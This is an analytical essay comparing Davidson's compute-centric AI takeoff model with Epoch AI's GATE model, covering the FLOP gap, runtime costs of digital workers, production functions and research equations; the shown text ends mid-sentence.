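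This remaining room matters because a developer can use it without waiting for more chips. Davidson describes a company that buys most of a chipmaker's output for a year and makes its training run 100 times larger than any before. That run would cross the FLOP gap if the gap were only two orders of magnitude. He notes that if training runs grow earlier, while AI is still weak, less room would remain for such a jump.

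### Why training is usually the limit in research

Tasks differ in how much compute it takes to run the AI that does them. Davidson's central estimate is 10^17 FLOP per second for the last task and 10^15 for the task at the 20% mark, both measured with 2020 algorithms. The same chips can therefore run 100 times as many AI systems on the easier task. (The two-group formula simplifies this by using a single N.)

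His runtime requirements span two orders of magnitude between those points, but his training requirements span four. One reason is that a system that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train, because developers also train larger systems on more data. The other is that some skills need long training episodes, such as months of work before it is clear whether a project succeeded. Long episodes increase the compute needed to train a system but not the compute needed to run it.

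Training a system normally takes so much more computation than running it that anyone who has just trained one can run a huge number of copies. Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires a training run of 10^36 FLOP. If that takes four months, or about ten million seconds, the chips perform 10^29 FLOP per second. A tenth of them could then run 100 billion systems at 10^17 FLOP per second each. With the 60-fold productivity advantage that Davidson gives AI in research, these would do the work of 6 trillion people, compared with the 1.6 million who do software research at the start. A comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes the same point using the simulation's default settings, under which training such a system takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running it for one human work-year.

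The runtime condition would matter if full automation needed much less training. A run of 10^31 FLOP, with the same runtime requirement, would give only 60 million digital researchers. Hardware research employs 16 million people, so the digital researchers could take over at most 79% of the tasks. Davidson tentatively estimates that runtime starts to delay hardware research at about this level of training. Goods production has a smaller margin because it employs billions of people and the productivity advantage is only sixfold. Even so, a tenth of the chips from the 10^36 run would do the work of about 600 billion people.

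Plentiful runtime compute can partly replace training, because a system with too little training for a task may still manage it if it can think for longer or make many attempts. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft objected that he had left this trade-off switched off, although the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer's analysis let runtime compute replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training. The trade-off appears to be on by default in the published simulation. Davidson writes that it can let AI automate software research much earlier, since that sector has far more runtime compute than it needs.

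### What counts as 20% of the tasks

The training condition can turn a forecast of training runs into a forecast of automation, but this requires an estimate of how much training AI needs for each share of the tasks. Davidson measures these shares by what people earned for the tasks in 2020. The world pays roughly $50 trillion a year for labor, so tasks for which people earn $500 billion make up 1%. An hour of a surgeon's planning therefore counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. Davidson defines tasks narrowly, such as one step in preparing a presentation, so that AI either can or can't do each one.

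The choice of year matters because a task tends to lose value once machines do it cheaply. The reviewer mentions translation as a possible example and suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010. The effect is larger over longer periods. Davidson agrees with a reader's guess that the industrial revolution automated more than 70% of tasks, weighted by their value before it began, yet people still had plenty to do.

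Davidson's list of tasks is fixed, so it doesn't include new tasks that emerge over time. He suggests that users who expect important new tasks should lower ρ and count those tasks when they choose the training requirement for full automation. A critic on the EA Forum replied that the requirement would then depend on how far the economy had changed by the time AI caught up, which is part of what the simulation is supposed to predict.

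The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows separate levels of automation for goods and services and for research and development, and the main measure of takeoff speed uses the level for goods and services. Research tasks clearly have lower runtime thresholds, since their productivity advantage is 60 instead of 6, so replacing a researcher takes a tenth as much compute as replacing a worker in goods and services. The default difference in training requirements is unconfirmed.

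Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he writes that when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the world economy, it will already have automated more than 20% of AI research, which speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. He gives a 30% chance that takeoff, measured from 20% to 100% of AI research, lasts less than three years, and a 70% chance that it lasts less than ten. Takeoff is shorter on his main measure, which covers tasks across the whole economy, with a median of 2.9 or 3.6 years depending on which published result is used.

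The reviewer saw arguments for expecting AI research to be automated late and for expecting it early. The research takes deep understanding and creativity, which suggests that it will be automated late. But much of it is coding, where a computer can often check the answer and so supply unlimited training data. Benchmarks also make progress easy to measure, little of the work is physical, and AI companies have a strong incentive to remove the remaining obstacles.

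### How wide is the FLOP gap?

Davidson ranks the FLOP gap second, after the requirement for full automation, among quantities that are both very important and very uncertain. He explains it using the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. If each task's area represents its economic value, the gap is the rise in water level, measured in orders of magnitude of training compute, between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it.

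Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude combines eight considerations, each with a weight from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for full automation | Limits the gap from above | 5 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Limits how low the gap can start | 3 |
| Length of training episodes | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3, probably about 5 | 4 |
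| Progress within one kind of task | More than 4, probably about 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | About 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

To estimate the differences between kinds of task, Davidson uses extrapolations of how language models improve with size. These imply that models can solve the easiest benchmark in a set at a scale four or five orders of magnitude smaller than the hardest requires. He reduces this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer training methods are more efficient, then adds two because real work varies more than benchmarks do. He also compares two systems of similar size. GPT-1, an early language model, took about 10^19 FLOP to train, and AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, took about 2×10^23.

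The estimate from human brains is much lower. Davidson concludes from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If AI systems scaled in the same way, a tenfold larger system, which takes about a hundred times as much training compute, would gain roughly 110 points. He thinks a gain of that size, equivalent to going from an IQ of 45 to 155, would cross the gap, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude wide. He points out that this estimate has a serious weakness because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

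The last consideration concerns jobs made up of many small tasks. Davidson's toy example has 100 small tasks, and every job uses 90 of them. If it isn't worth reorganizing a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, hardly any automation happens until AI can do most of the tasks, and then nearly every job is automated at about the same time. The gap between little automation and nearly full automation would then look narrow, even if AI's abilities had risen slowly.

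The reviewer thought that some of this evidence had little bearing on the distance between the easiest and hardest kinds of paid work. One example was the amount of training that takes AI from a mediocre Go player to the best in the world. This was a poor guide because AI had already passed the best people in some fields before it had begun to compete in others. The reviewer also argued that several of the estimates were lower bounds, which should not be averaged. If one argument shows that the gap is at least one order of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four.

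Davidson's published version includes Moravec's picture, which the reviewer had recommended, and lists lower bounds separately from best guesses. But a weighted average still informs his overall figure. The reviewer's point about lower bounds seems right, and it suggests a gap of five or more orders of magnitude. The main support for a lower number is the difficulty of automating part of a job. The reviewer objected to this too, because a delay in adopting AI can shorten the measured takeoff without producing the same course of events as a truly narrow gap. Davidson says he wouldn't be surprised by a gap of one or eight. He also varies the gap with the compute required for full automation, from two or three orders of magnitude at 10^30 FLOP to five or six at 10^38 FLOP or more.

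### How a harder last task can make the first ones easier

The simulation needs a training requirement for every task, but the FLOP gap fixes only two points, 20% and full automation. Davidson calls his method of filling in the others "pretty hacky". The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It then sets each requirement a number of steps below the one for full automation: four for 50% automation, seven for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the first task. Straight lines on the same scale connect these points.

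The critic on the EA Forum noticed an odd consequence. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training than Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20%. They would enter 10^39 instead of 10^36 for full automation and widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. The code then gives these requirements:

| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | Harder last tasks |
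|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| First task | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

A wider gap doesn't change the training requirement for 20% automation, but it lowers the requirements for all levels below that, because it widens the steps between levels and the code uses the same steps on both sides of the 20% mark. The requirement for 6% automation, at which the world wakes up to AI, falls by a factor of almost ten. In the original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year before the wake-up, so tenfold growth would take about two and a half years. The critic found that the wake-up came about that much earlier. The earlier investment also brings 20% automation forward, even though its requirement is the same.

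The early 6% milestone can arrive sooner even when the 20% mark gets harder to reach. The critic started from the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects full automation to need far less training than Davidson does. Raising the training requirement for full automation from 3×10^29 to 10^33, and the gap between the 20% mark and full automation from two orders of magnitude to five, makes the 20% mark about three times harder to reach. Under the code's rule, the same change makes the 6% mark about three times easier to reach.

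To separate the requirements below 20% from those above it, the critic rewrote the code so that each requirement below 20% is a fixed fraction of the requirement at 20%. Making the last tasks harder then didn't change the early milestones, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. The critic also tested the opposite case, in which a new algorithm takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them almost at once. The original code delayed the wake-up by about three years, because it also raised the requirements for easy tasks toward the requirement at 20%. It brought full automation forward by little more than a year, compared with 3.4 years in the rewritten version.

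According to the critic, Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, we should expect them to lie closer together below it too. That is reasonable if someone widens the gap because they think tasks vary more in difficulty than they had assumed. It is much less convincing if their reason applies only to the last tasks, such as a need for long and expensive trial-and-error training. The critic accepts that the rewritten code also has a fault, because new evidence about the hard tasks never changes its estimate for the easiest ones. Neither rule suits every case, and a separate setting for the lower part of the range would be better than either.

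Davidson expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the default in his code makes it about half as large. The critic calculates that correcting this in the rewritten version would make full automation arrive a little over two years earlier.

The critic objects more broadly that a single real-world cause may change several settings at once. Davidson concludes that, for a given requirement for full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes earlier. This holds in the simulation because a wider gap makes all the other tasks easier to automate. But if the gap is wide because AI is hard to fit into people's work, AI may also be a poorer substitute for people in research. When the critic lowered the research ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, switched off the trade-off between training and runtime, and widened the gap to seven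 orders of magnitude, takeoff became slower and full automation came later. Epoch's code could represent such links, since users can set correlations between inputs when they run the simulation many times, but they have to decide how strong the correlations are.

The lower end of the range looks too high in light of later AI systems. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that the leading systems of late 2024 had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train and could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's default requirement for even the first task is 10^30. The update keeps his gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% and 100% of tasks but moves the whole scale down, which reduces the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2×10^32. The estimate for the hardest tasks is therefore based on an observation about some of the easiest, and only the assumed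 spread connects the two. In the updated simulation, AI also reached about 20% of research tasks in 2025, a jump that the update attributes to the shape of the curve.

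## How does GATE turn tasks into output?

GATE turns effective compute into output in three steps. Training determines the share of tasks that AI can do, runtime compute supplies digital workers for those tasks, and a production function combines the bundle of tasks, T, with capital and a fixed factor.

GATE's bundle of tasks includes physical work, which Davidson leaves to capital. Once AI in GATE can do every task, it can also fit pipes and pick fruit. In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that AI without a body would probably need extra equipment, such as robots, but the model leaves out that cost.

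The default values below come from Epoch AI's documentation, and the ranges from the technical paper, *GATE*:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for full automation, in effective FLOP | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to full automation | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Runtime for one digital worker on the easiest task, in effective FLOP a year | 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
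| Increase in that requirement from the easiest task to the hardest, in orders of magnitude | 9 | 7 to 11 |
| Most extra runtime that can stand in for training | 10^5 times | 10^3 to 10^7 times |
| Orders of magnitude of runtime that replace one of training | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Substitution parameter between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Exponent on capital, α | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Exponent on the fixed factor, μ | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

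### From training to the automated share

Let C be the size of the largest training run, adjusted for the runtime that can stand in for training. Until C reaches a threshold, C_start, the automated share f stays at its initial value, f₀. Once C reaches C_full, f is 1. Between the two,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

so each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of percentage points.

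The FLOP gap fraction determines C_start. At the beginning of 2025, the largest training run in the model is 5×10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of full automation. The gap is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, which puts C_start at about 10^30.6 FLOP. Above this point, each order of magnitude automates another 15% of all tasks. The paper's formula for the fraction starts the gap at 20% automation, as Davidson does, but its automation function starts it at f₀. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's best guess of four.

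Developers can use more runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run. By default, 100 times more runtime compute makes up for a training run that is 10 times too small, and runtime compute can increase by a factor of up to 100,000. C can therefore be up to 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than the actual training run. Automation begins to rise when the largest run reaches about 10^28.1 FLOP, some 230 times its starting size, and is complete at 10^34 FLOP.

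Defining the gap as a fraction avoids the odd result in Davidson's code, where making the last tasks harder to automate makes the first ones easier. If a GATE user raises the training requirement for full automation by three orders of magnitude, C_start also rises, by 1.35 orders of magnitude. A user who thinks only the last tasks are harder therefore has to raise the fraction from 55% to about 65% to keep C_start unchanged.

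Epoch AI needed some automation at the start because runtime compute would otherwise be worthless. It chose the initial 10% mainly by working backwards from computing's share of world output, not by counting tasks. That share had risen to about 0.1% by the 2000s, and the production function gives roughly the same share when AI does a tenth of the tasks. The 10% therefore depends on ρ and on the runtime requirements, both of which are uncertain.

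### What a digital worker costs

The number of digital workers on task i is the runtime compute assigned to the task divided by the amount that matches one human worker:

Nᵢ = Cᵢ / Rᵢ

Epoch AI bases the compute requirement for the easiest task on software that reads printed characters. An early system took about a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second all year would take 6×10^14 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up to 10^15. For the hardest task, it starts from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 3×10^22 FLOP a year and adds one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient, which gives 10^24. The requirement rises exponentially from the easiest task to the hardest, so a task halfway between them needs 10^19.5 FLOP a year.

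These are minimum requirements, which apply when the largest training run is big enough for the task. If the run is too small by some factor, the default settings multiply the requirement by the square of that factor. Extra runtime compute can make up for a shortfall of up to a factor of about 316 (2.5 orders of magnitude), so when a task first becomes automatable, a digital worker on it needs 100,000 times the eventual minimum. Under the defaults, when AI can do half of all tasks, about 12% of tasks have reached their minimum requirement and another 38% still depend on extra runtime compute.

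A training run ten times larger therefore makes another 15% of tasks automatable and makes digital workers up to a hundred times cheaper on tasks that AI could already do. The planner weighs these gains against runtime compute, which adds digital workers immediately but has to be paid for every year.

AI may be too expensive for a task at first, so f measures what AI could do. Potlogea and Ho likewise note that the systems can do the tasks in the shares they report but do not necessarily do them yet.

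Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thinks its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He was mainly concerned about research and chip production. Speed is not much of a problem in goods production, because a system that works twice as fast can count as two digital workers. Quality is harder to fit in, because some AI may do things that people couldn't do in any number, and the model can't represent that by adding digital workers. Training also loses its value in the model once AI can do everything people do, so the planner stops training. Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation.

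### How the planner divides compute between easy and hard tasks

The two-group formula gives every automated task the same number of digital workers, which is the best arrangement only if a digital worker needs the same amount of compute on every task. In GATE, that requirement varies by nine orders of magnitude across tasks, so the planner has to decide how far to favor the tasks that need less compute.

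The best division is one in which moving a little compute from one automated task to another gains nothing. An extra digital worker on task i adds an amount proportional to Nᵢ^(ρ−1) to the bundle and costs Rᵢ, so a unit of compute adds an amount proportional to

Nᵢ^(ρ−1) / Rᵢ

Setting this equal across automated tasks and solving for Nᵢ gives

Nᵢ ∝ Rᵢ^(−1/(1−ρ))

Multiplying by Rᵢ gives the compute that each task receives:

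Cᵢ ∝ Rᵢ^(−ρ/(1−ρ))

With ρ = −0.5, a task's digital workers are proportional to R^(−2/3) and its compute to R^(1/3). If one task needs 1,000 times as much compute per digital worker as another, it gets 10 times as much compute and a hundredth as many digital workers. The planner gives the harder task more compute because its output is scarce, but not enough to give it as many digital workers as the other task.

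Suppose that half the automated tasks need 1 unit of compute per digital worker, the other half need 1,000, and there are 11,000 units to divide between the two halves. The last column combines the two amounts of work in a CES function with ρ = −0.5:

| Rule | Digital workers, easy half | Digital workers, hard half | Combined work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of digital workers | 11 | 11 | 11 |
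| Equal compute | 5,500 | 5.5 | 21 |
| Best division | 1,000 | 10 | 33 |

If ρ were 0, the best division would give every task equal compute. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the best division approaches equal numbers of digital workers on each task, because output then depends only on the task with the fewest workers. If ρ were above 0, the hard tasks would get less compute than the easy ones.

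At GATE's default substitution parameter of −0.65, a task that is 1,000 times more demanding gets 15 times as much compute but 1/66 as many digital workers. Once AI does everything at minimum cost, the hardest task gets about 3,500 times as much compute as the easiest but 1/285,000 as many digital workers.

The number of digital workers is therefore a poor measure of how much AI contributes. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year of runtime compute. Spread in the best way over the first tenth of tasks, this supports 3.7 trillion digital workers, about a thousand for every person in the workforce. If human and digital workers were each paid what their last unit of work adds, the digital workers would earn only about 0.03% of the income that goes to the bundle, because their work is already so plentiful that more of it is worth almost nothing.

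At the other extreme, when AI can do every task with the minimum compute it requires, the bundle is proportional to runtime compute. Matching what today's 3.6 billion workers would produce without AI would then take about 1.7×10^31 FLOP a year, or 1,700 times the starting amount. That is about 5×10^21 FLOP per worker, much closer to what the hardest task requires than to what the easiest does.

This rule saves a great deal of calculation in the simulation. The solver only has to search for the best division of output (among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research) and of compute (between training and runtime). The rule then determines how much runtime compute goes to each task.

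### From the bundle to output

Epoch AI's production function for goods and services is

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where F is the fixed factor, K leaves out chips, and A (total factor productivity) stays constant. Within the bundle, the amount of work on an automated task is the number of people plus the number of digital workers assigned to it, Lᵢ + Nᵢ, and on any other task it is just Lᵢ.

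People and AI are thus perfect substitutes within an automated task. They complement each other only because they do different tasks. Epoch AI published a review of the paper in which an economist calls the constant ρ a significant limitation. For example, AI might first do routine work that makes experienced professionals more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. The reviewer suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy. Epoch AI also describes its treatment of the relationship between people and AI as quite simplified.

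With the default exponents, the function is Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35. Doubling the bundle raises output by 57%, doubling capital raises it by 27%, and doubling both doubles it.

This last property explains why growth can stay high in the model without any general technological progress. In an ordinary growth model, people can invest in more machines but not in more workers, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. When AI can do every task, people can invest output in more labor as well as more machines. Epoch AI calls this "labor accumulation" and expects the economy to approach AK growth, in which output is proportional to inputs that people can accumulate.

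In the review, the economist objects to the term "digital worker" because only chips and algorithms accumulate. A digital worker is a running copy of a program, which someone can switch on or off at any time. Epoch AI calls the term a metaphor, and the equations don't depend on it.

### What happens to displaced people

GATE has two settings for what happens to workers when AI takes over their tasks. By default, they move immediately to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. In the alternative, each worker has the skills for only one task and can never switch. Epoch AI considers the default relatively aggressive and the alternative extremely conservative. It left out intermediate cases because workers would then have to choose new tasks partly by when they expected AI to take over those too. This would tie the allocation of workers to the planner's investment decisions.

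To compare the settings, suppose that digital workers are unlimited, so that only the human tasks limit the bundle. If people can't move, each remaining task keeps the same amount of work as before automation. Setting that amount to 1 leaves

T = [ (1−f) · 1^ρ ]^(1/ρ) = (1−f)^(1/ρ)

If people move freely, the ceiling is the earlier (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1), which is higher by a factor of 1/(1−f).

At f = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the ceilings are 8 with free movement and 4 without. Raising them to the power 0.65 gives the corresponding limits on output when capital is fixed, which are 3.9 and 2.5. The default ρ of −0.65 makes tasks slightly stronger complements and all the ceilings slightly lower:

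| Share automated | Bundle, people move | Bundle, people can't move | Output, people move | Output, people can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 75% | 34 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 45 | 10 |

The last column is exactly 1/(1−f). This is a coincidence of the default parameter values, because the 0.65 in the exponent on the bundle cancels the 0.65 in ρ.

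These figures compare output with that of an economy in which people do every task. GATE starts in 2025 with a tenth of tasks automated and so many digital workers on them that the economy has already had nearly all of the gain from automating them. If capital doesn't grow, automating half of all tasks could multiply 2025 output by at most 2.6 with free movement and 1.8 without it.

Epoch AI's illustration of ρ is easy to misread. According to its documentation, if ρ is −0.5 and the labor on a third of the tasks becomes infinite, "total output would increase by 2.25×". This is correct for the bundle of tasks if people can't move between them, since (2/3)^(−2) is 2.25, but with the default exponent world output would rise by a factor of only 1.7. If people could move, as they can by default, the bundle would rise by a factor of 3.4 and world output by a factor of 2.2.

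The paper describes the no-movement setting in two ways. Its overview and list of limitations refer to displaced people leaving the labor force permanently, but the production function keeps them at their old task, working alongside AI. With unlimited digital workers the difference disappears, because a few more people on the task add nothing. When AI labor is scarce, automating a task with too few digital workers would reduce output if displaced people left, but if they stay, automation can't reduce the amount of work on any task.

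People who stay also change how the planner should divide compute, because the rule for Nᵢ then applies to the total number of workers on a task, human and digital. If a task takes AI so much compute that the people already on it exceed the total the rule gives, the task should get no compute.

Epoch AI says that the choice between the settings usually has a modest effect on the path of output. This may be partly because, under the formulas, keeping people in place lowers the output ceiling by about a third at 50% automation, and the gap, which widens with more automation, matters only while people still have tasks that AI can't do.

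### Why capital sets no ceiling

In GATE, only the tasks that AI can't do limit the output from abundant AI labor. Once AI can do every task (f = 1), T grows in proportion to runtime compute, and output, which scales with T^0.65, grows without limit even if nobody builds another factory. In Davidson's model, the outer function is a CES function that treats its inputs as complements, so fixed capital still limits output to about four times its starting level.

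Part of that contrast comes from the different capital shares. The table below removes this part by giving both functions GATE's share of 35%. Capital stays fixed, and the CES function has an outer ρ of −0.5:

| Bundle, relative to the start | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, CES |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 7.3 |
| 1 million | 7,900 | 8.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.2 |

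The choice of function makes a moderate difference when the bundle grows tenfold, but when it grows a thousandfold, one function gives an answer twelve times the other's. The two models are therefore much closer in the early years of automation, when the tasks left to people limit the bundle, than at the end.

Taken literally, the Cobb-Douglas function implies that today's buildings, roads and machines could support almost any level of output. GATE does limit computing itself, based on the heat that chips give off and how efficient algorithms can become. If the world reached both default limits and used all the compute as runtime, the bundle would be nearly 100 billion times its present size, and output would be more than ten million times its present level with no new capital. The simulation never follows this path, because the planner also invests in capital, but the example shows that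 a shortage of equipment can do little to hold back production in GATE.

The fixed factor doesn't cap output either. Its exponent is 0 by default, so it has no effect. Even with the exponent at 0.3, the top of the range, output rises by a factor of about 126 when the bundle and capital both grow a thousandfold. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a fixed supply of land slows growth, but enough labor and capital can always make up for it.

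Epoch AI uses the Cobb-Douglas form mainly because it is standard. The paper describes the function as a slightly modified version of the one in ordinary growth models, and focuses on the new part, the gradual replacement of people across tasks. The bottlenecks GATE is meant to represent come from tasks that AI can't yet do. The default exponent is loosely based on historical estimates of capital's share of income, which are generally around 35%.

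These reasons justify the choice as a starting point, but they don't show that capital and labor would remain such good substitutes once labor became almost free. The historical data come from economies where the amount of labor per machine changed slowly. In the review, the economist also asks for a better explanation of the model's macroeconomic formulas. Epoch AI lists the limited flexibility between labor, capital and the fixed factor as a shortcoming, and says later releases may make them complements.

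Some results don't depend on the outer function. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a related model that combines capital with a composite of human labor and AI in a Cobb-Douglas function. To test whether its results depended on that choice, the paper replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function. More AI lowered wages only when the outer elasticity was below the inner elasticity times capital's share of income. With the model's inner elasticity of 2, that threshold is about 0.67.

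In GATE, the inner elasticity is 0.61 and capital's share is 35%, so the threshold is 0.21. GATE's outer elasticity of 1 is well above that, and so is 0.67, the elasticity that corresponds to an outer ρ of −0.5. Under either outer function, adding digital workers therefore raises the value of people's work on the remaining tasks, as long as the set of automated tasks doesn't change. The choice of outer function still makes a large difference to how much output rises.

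## Why are there no tasks in GATE's research sectors, and what does that assume?

GATE's hardware and software research sectors contain no people, digital workers or tasks. The planner spends part of world output on each, and a formula determines how much that spending improves chips or algorithms.

### The research equations

For software, the formula in Epoch AI's documentation is

g = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

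Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, S is the efficiency reached so far (1 at the start of 2025), and I is the money spent on software research in a year. Hardware research follows the same formula, with FLOP per dollar in place of S and its own values for the three constants:

- λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress. The default is 0.14 in both sectors, so doubling the budget raises the growth rate by 10%.
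- φ sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one.
- θ scales the result to match growth at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware.

If spending grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast, so this ratio corresponds to r, Davidson's measure of the returns to research. Davidson's rule is the same equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1/r.

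The documentation gives λ/φ as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, the same values that Davidson uses for r. The values of φ in the technical paper imply much lower ratios, 1.8 and 0.44, because the paper calculates φ from a λ of 0.4, while the documentation applies the ratio to a reduced λ of 0.14. The 0.4 is an estimate for programmers working on the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI multiplied it by 0.35 to allow for "price effects", because a 1% larger budget buys less than 1% more research labor.

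GATE caps both efficiencies. It multiplies each one's growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching 0 at the cap. By default, software can improve 10,000-fold from its 2025 level and FLOP per dollar 100,000-fold. A hundredfold improvement in software is two of its four possible tenfold improvements, so at that point software progresses half as fast as the formula alone would give.

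The hardware cap comes from estimates of how energy-efficient current chip technology can become. Epoch AI calls the software cap "highly speculative". It is based on the assumption that algorithms can improve by about four more orders of magnitude, roughly as much as they have since 2014. A comparison with the human brain that Davidson uses would allow about twelve orders of magnitude.

### Why GATE counts money instead of labor

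Epoch AI uses total investment for simplicity. The model then doesn't have to track how much human and AI labor goes into research, which saves a lot of calculation. The solver already searches for five numbers per simulated year, or 800 over the typical 160 years. Building research out of tasks would add at least four more per year, to divide people and runtime compute among goods, hardware research and software research. Davidson avoids this by setting those divisions in advance.

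Epoch AI also argues that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI reduces the need for human researchers. Users who expect people to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ. But λ is fixed for the entire run, so they can't model research whose dependence on people changes over time.

The default better fits research that depends on people. The price effect presumably reflects a limited supply of researchers, so part of any extra money raises their pay. Once AI systems can do the work, extra money could buy more runtime compute instead, and the case for the 0.35 factor would weaken. Without that factor, λ would be 0.4, and doubling the budget would speed up progress by 32% instead of 10%.

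In 1991, Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer used the term "lab equipment" specification for models in which research uses up output, in contrast to models in which scientists produce new knowledge from existing knowledge. GATE combines the two approaches by adapting its research equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, in which the input is the number of researchers, and replacing researchers with money. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With money as the input, research can expand as fast as output does.

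In a lab-equipment model, a unit of output always buys the same amount of research input. This assumption is mild as long as new technology makes research and goods cheaper at about the same pace, but it is much stronger in a model of AI, because AI might make programming and chip design cheap long before it can build houses.

### What a dollar of research contains

GATE's planner spends output on research, so research in effect has the same inputs as goods production, including the capital that Davidson leaves out of software research.

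GATE also assumes, in effect, that AI can do the same share of tasks in research as in the whole economy. When AI can do half of all tasks in the world economy, for example, it can do half of the tasks in software research. Under this assumption, AI can speed up research only by raising output or by leading the planner to invest a larger share of output in research.

The effect through output is weak at the default values. The table below gives an upper limit on this effect at each level of automation, calculated from the published equations. It assumes unlimited digital workers on the automated tasks, people who move freely to the remaining tasks, fixed capital and a constant share of output spent on research. The last column compares growth rates at the same level of software efficiency.

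| Share of tasks automated | Output, relative to 2025 | Increase in the growth rate of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 1 | None |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 15% |
| 90% | 38 | 66% |

Epoch AI puts spending on software research at $5 billion a year at the start of 2025, less than 0.005% of world output. Raising it to 1% of output would multiply it by 220 and more than double the rate of progress, even if AI did none of the research. The planner could make this increase at once, because the adjustment costs that slow the expansion of chips and other capital don't apply to research.

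GATE therefore can't represent a world in which AI automates AI research ahead of the rest of the economy, as Davidson expects. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later model, shows how much this can matter. It separates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

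GATE can't represent that scenario because it has a single automated share and only the economic loop. If AI learns research tasks sooner than the average task, research in GATE moves too slowly during the transition. If research tasks are among the last to be automated, GATE overstates AI's contribution to research.

### When does software progress accelerate?

The difference between buying research and building it from tasks is easiest to see after full automation. Keep the number of chips and the stock of capital fixed. Let the planner spend a constant share of output on software research and a constant share of compute on running AI, and assume that every task has reached its minimum runtime requirement. Without the caps, GATE's published equations then imply the following:

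1. AI does practically all the work, so the bundle of tasks, T, is proportional to software efficiency, S.
2. Output is proportional to S^(1−α−μ), where α is the exponent on capital and μ the exponent on the fixed factor. Research spending is a constant share of output, so it rises in the same proportion.
3. Putting this spending into the research equation makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ(1−α−μ) − φ).

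Software progress accelerates if that last exponent is positive, which means

(λ/φ) · (1−α−μ) > 1

With the default exponents, 1−α−μ is 0.65, so λ/φ has to exceed 1.54.

In Davidson's simplest software sector, research input is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, this input is proportional to S, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the same test, comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Outside GATE, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this comparison conventional.

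The two conditions give opposite answers for the same returns to research:

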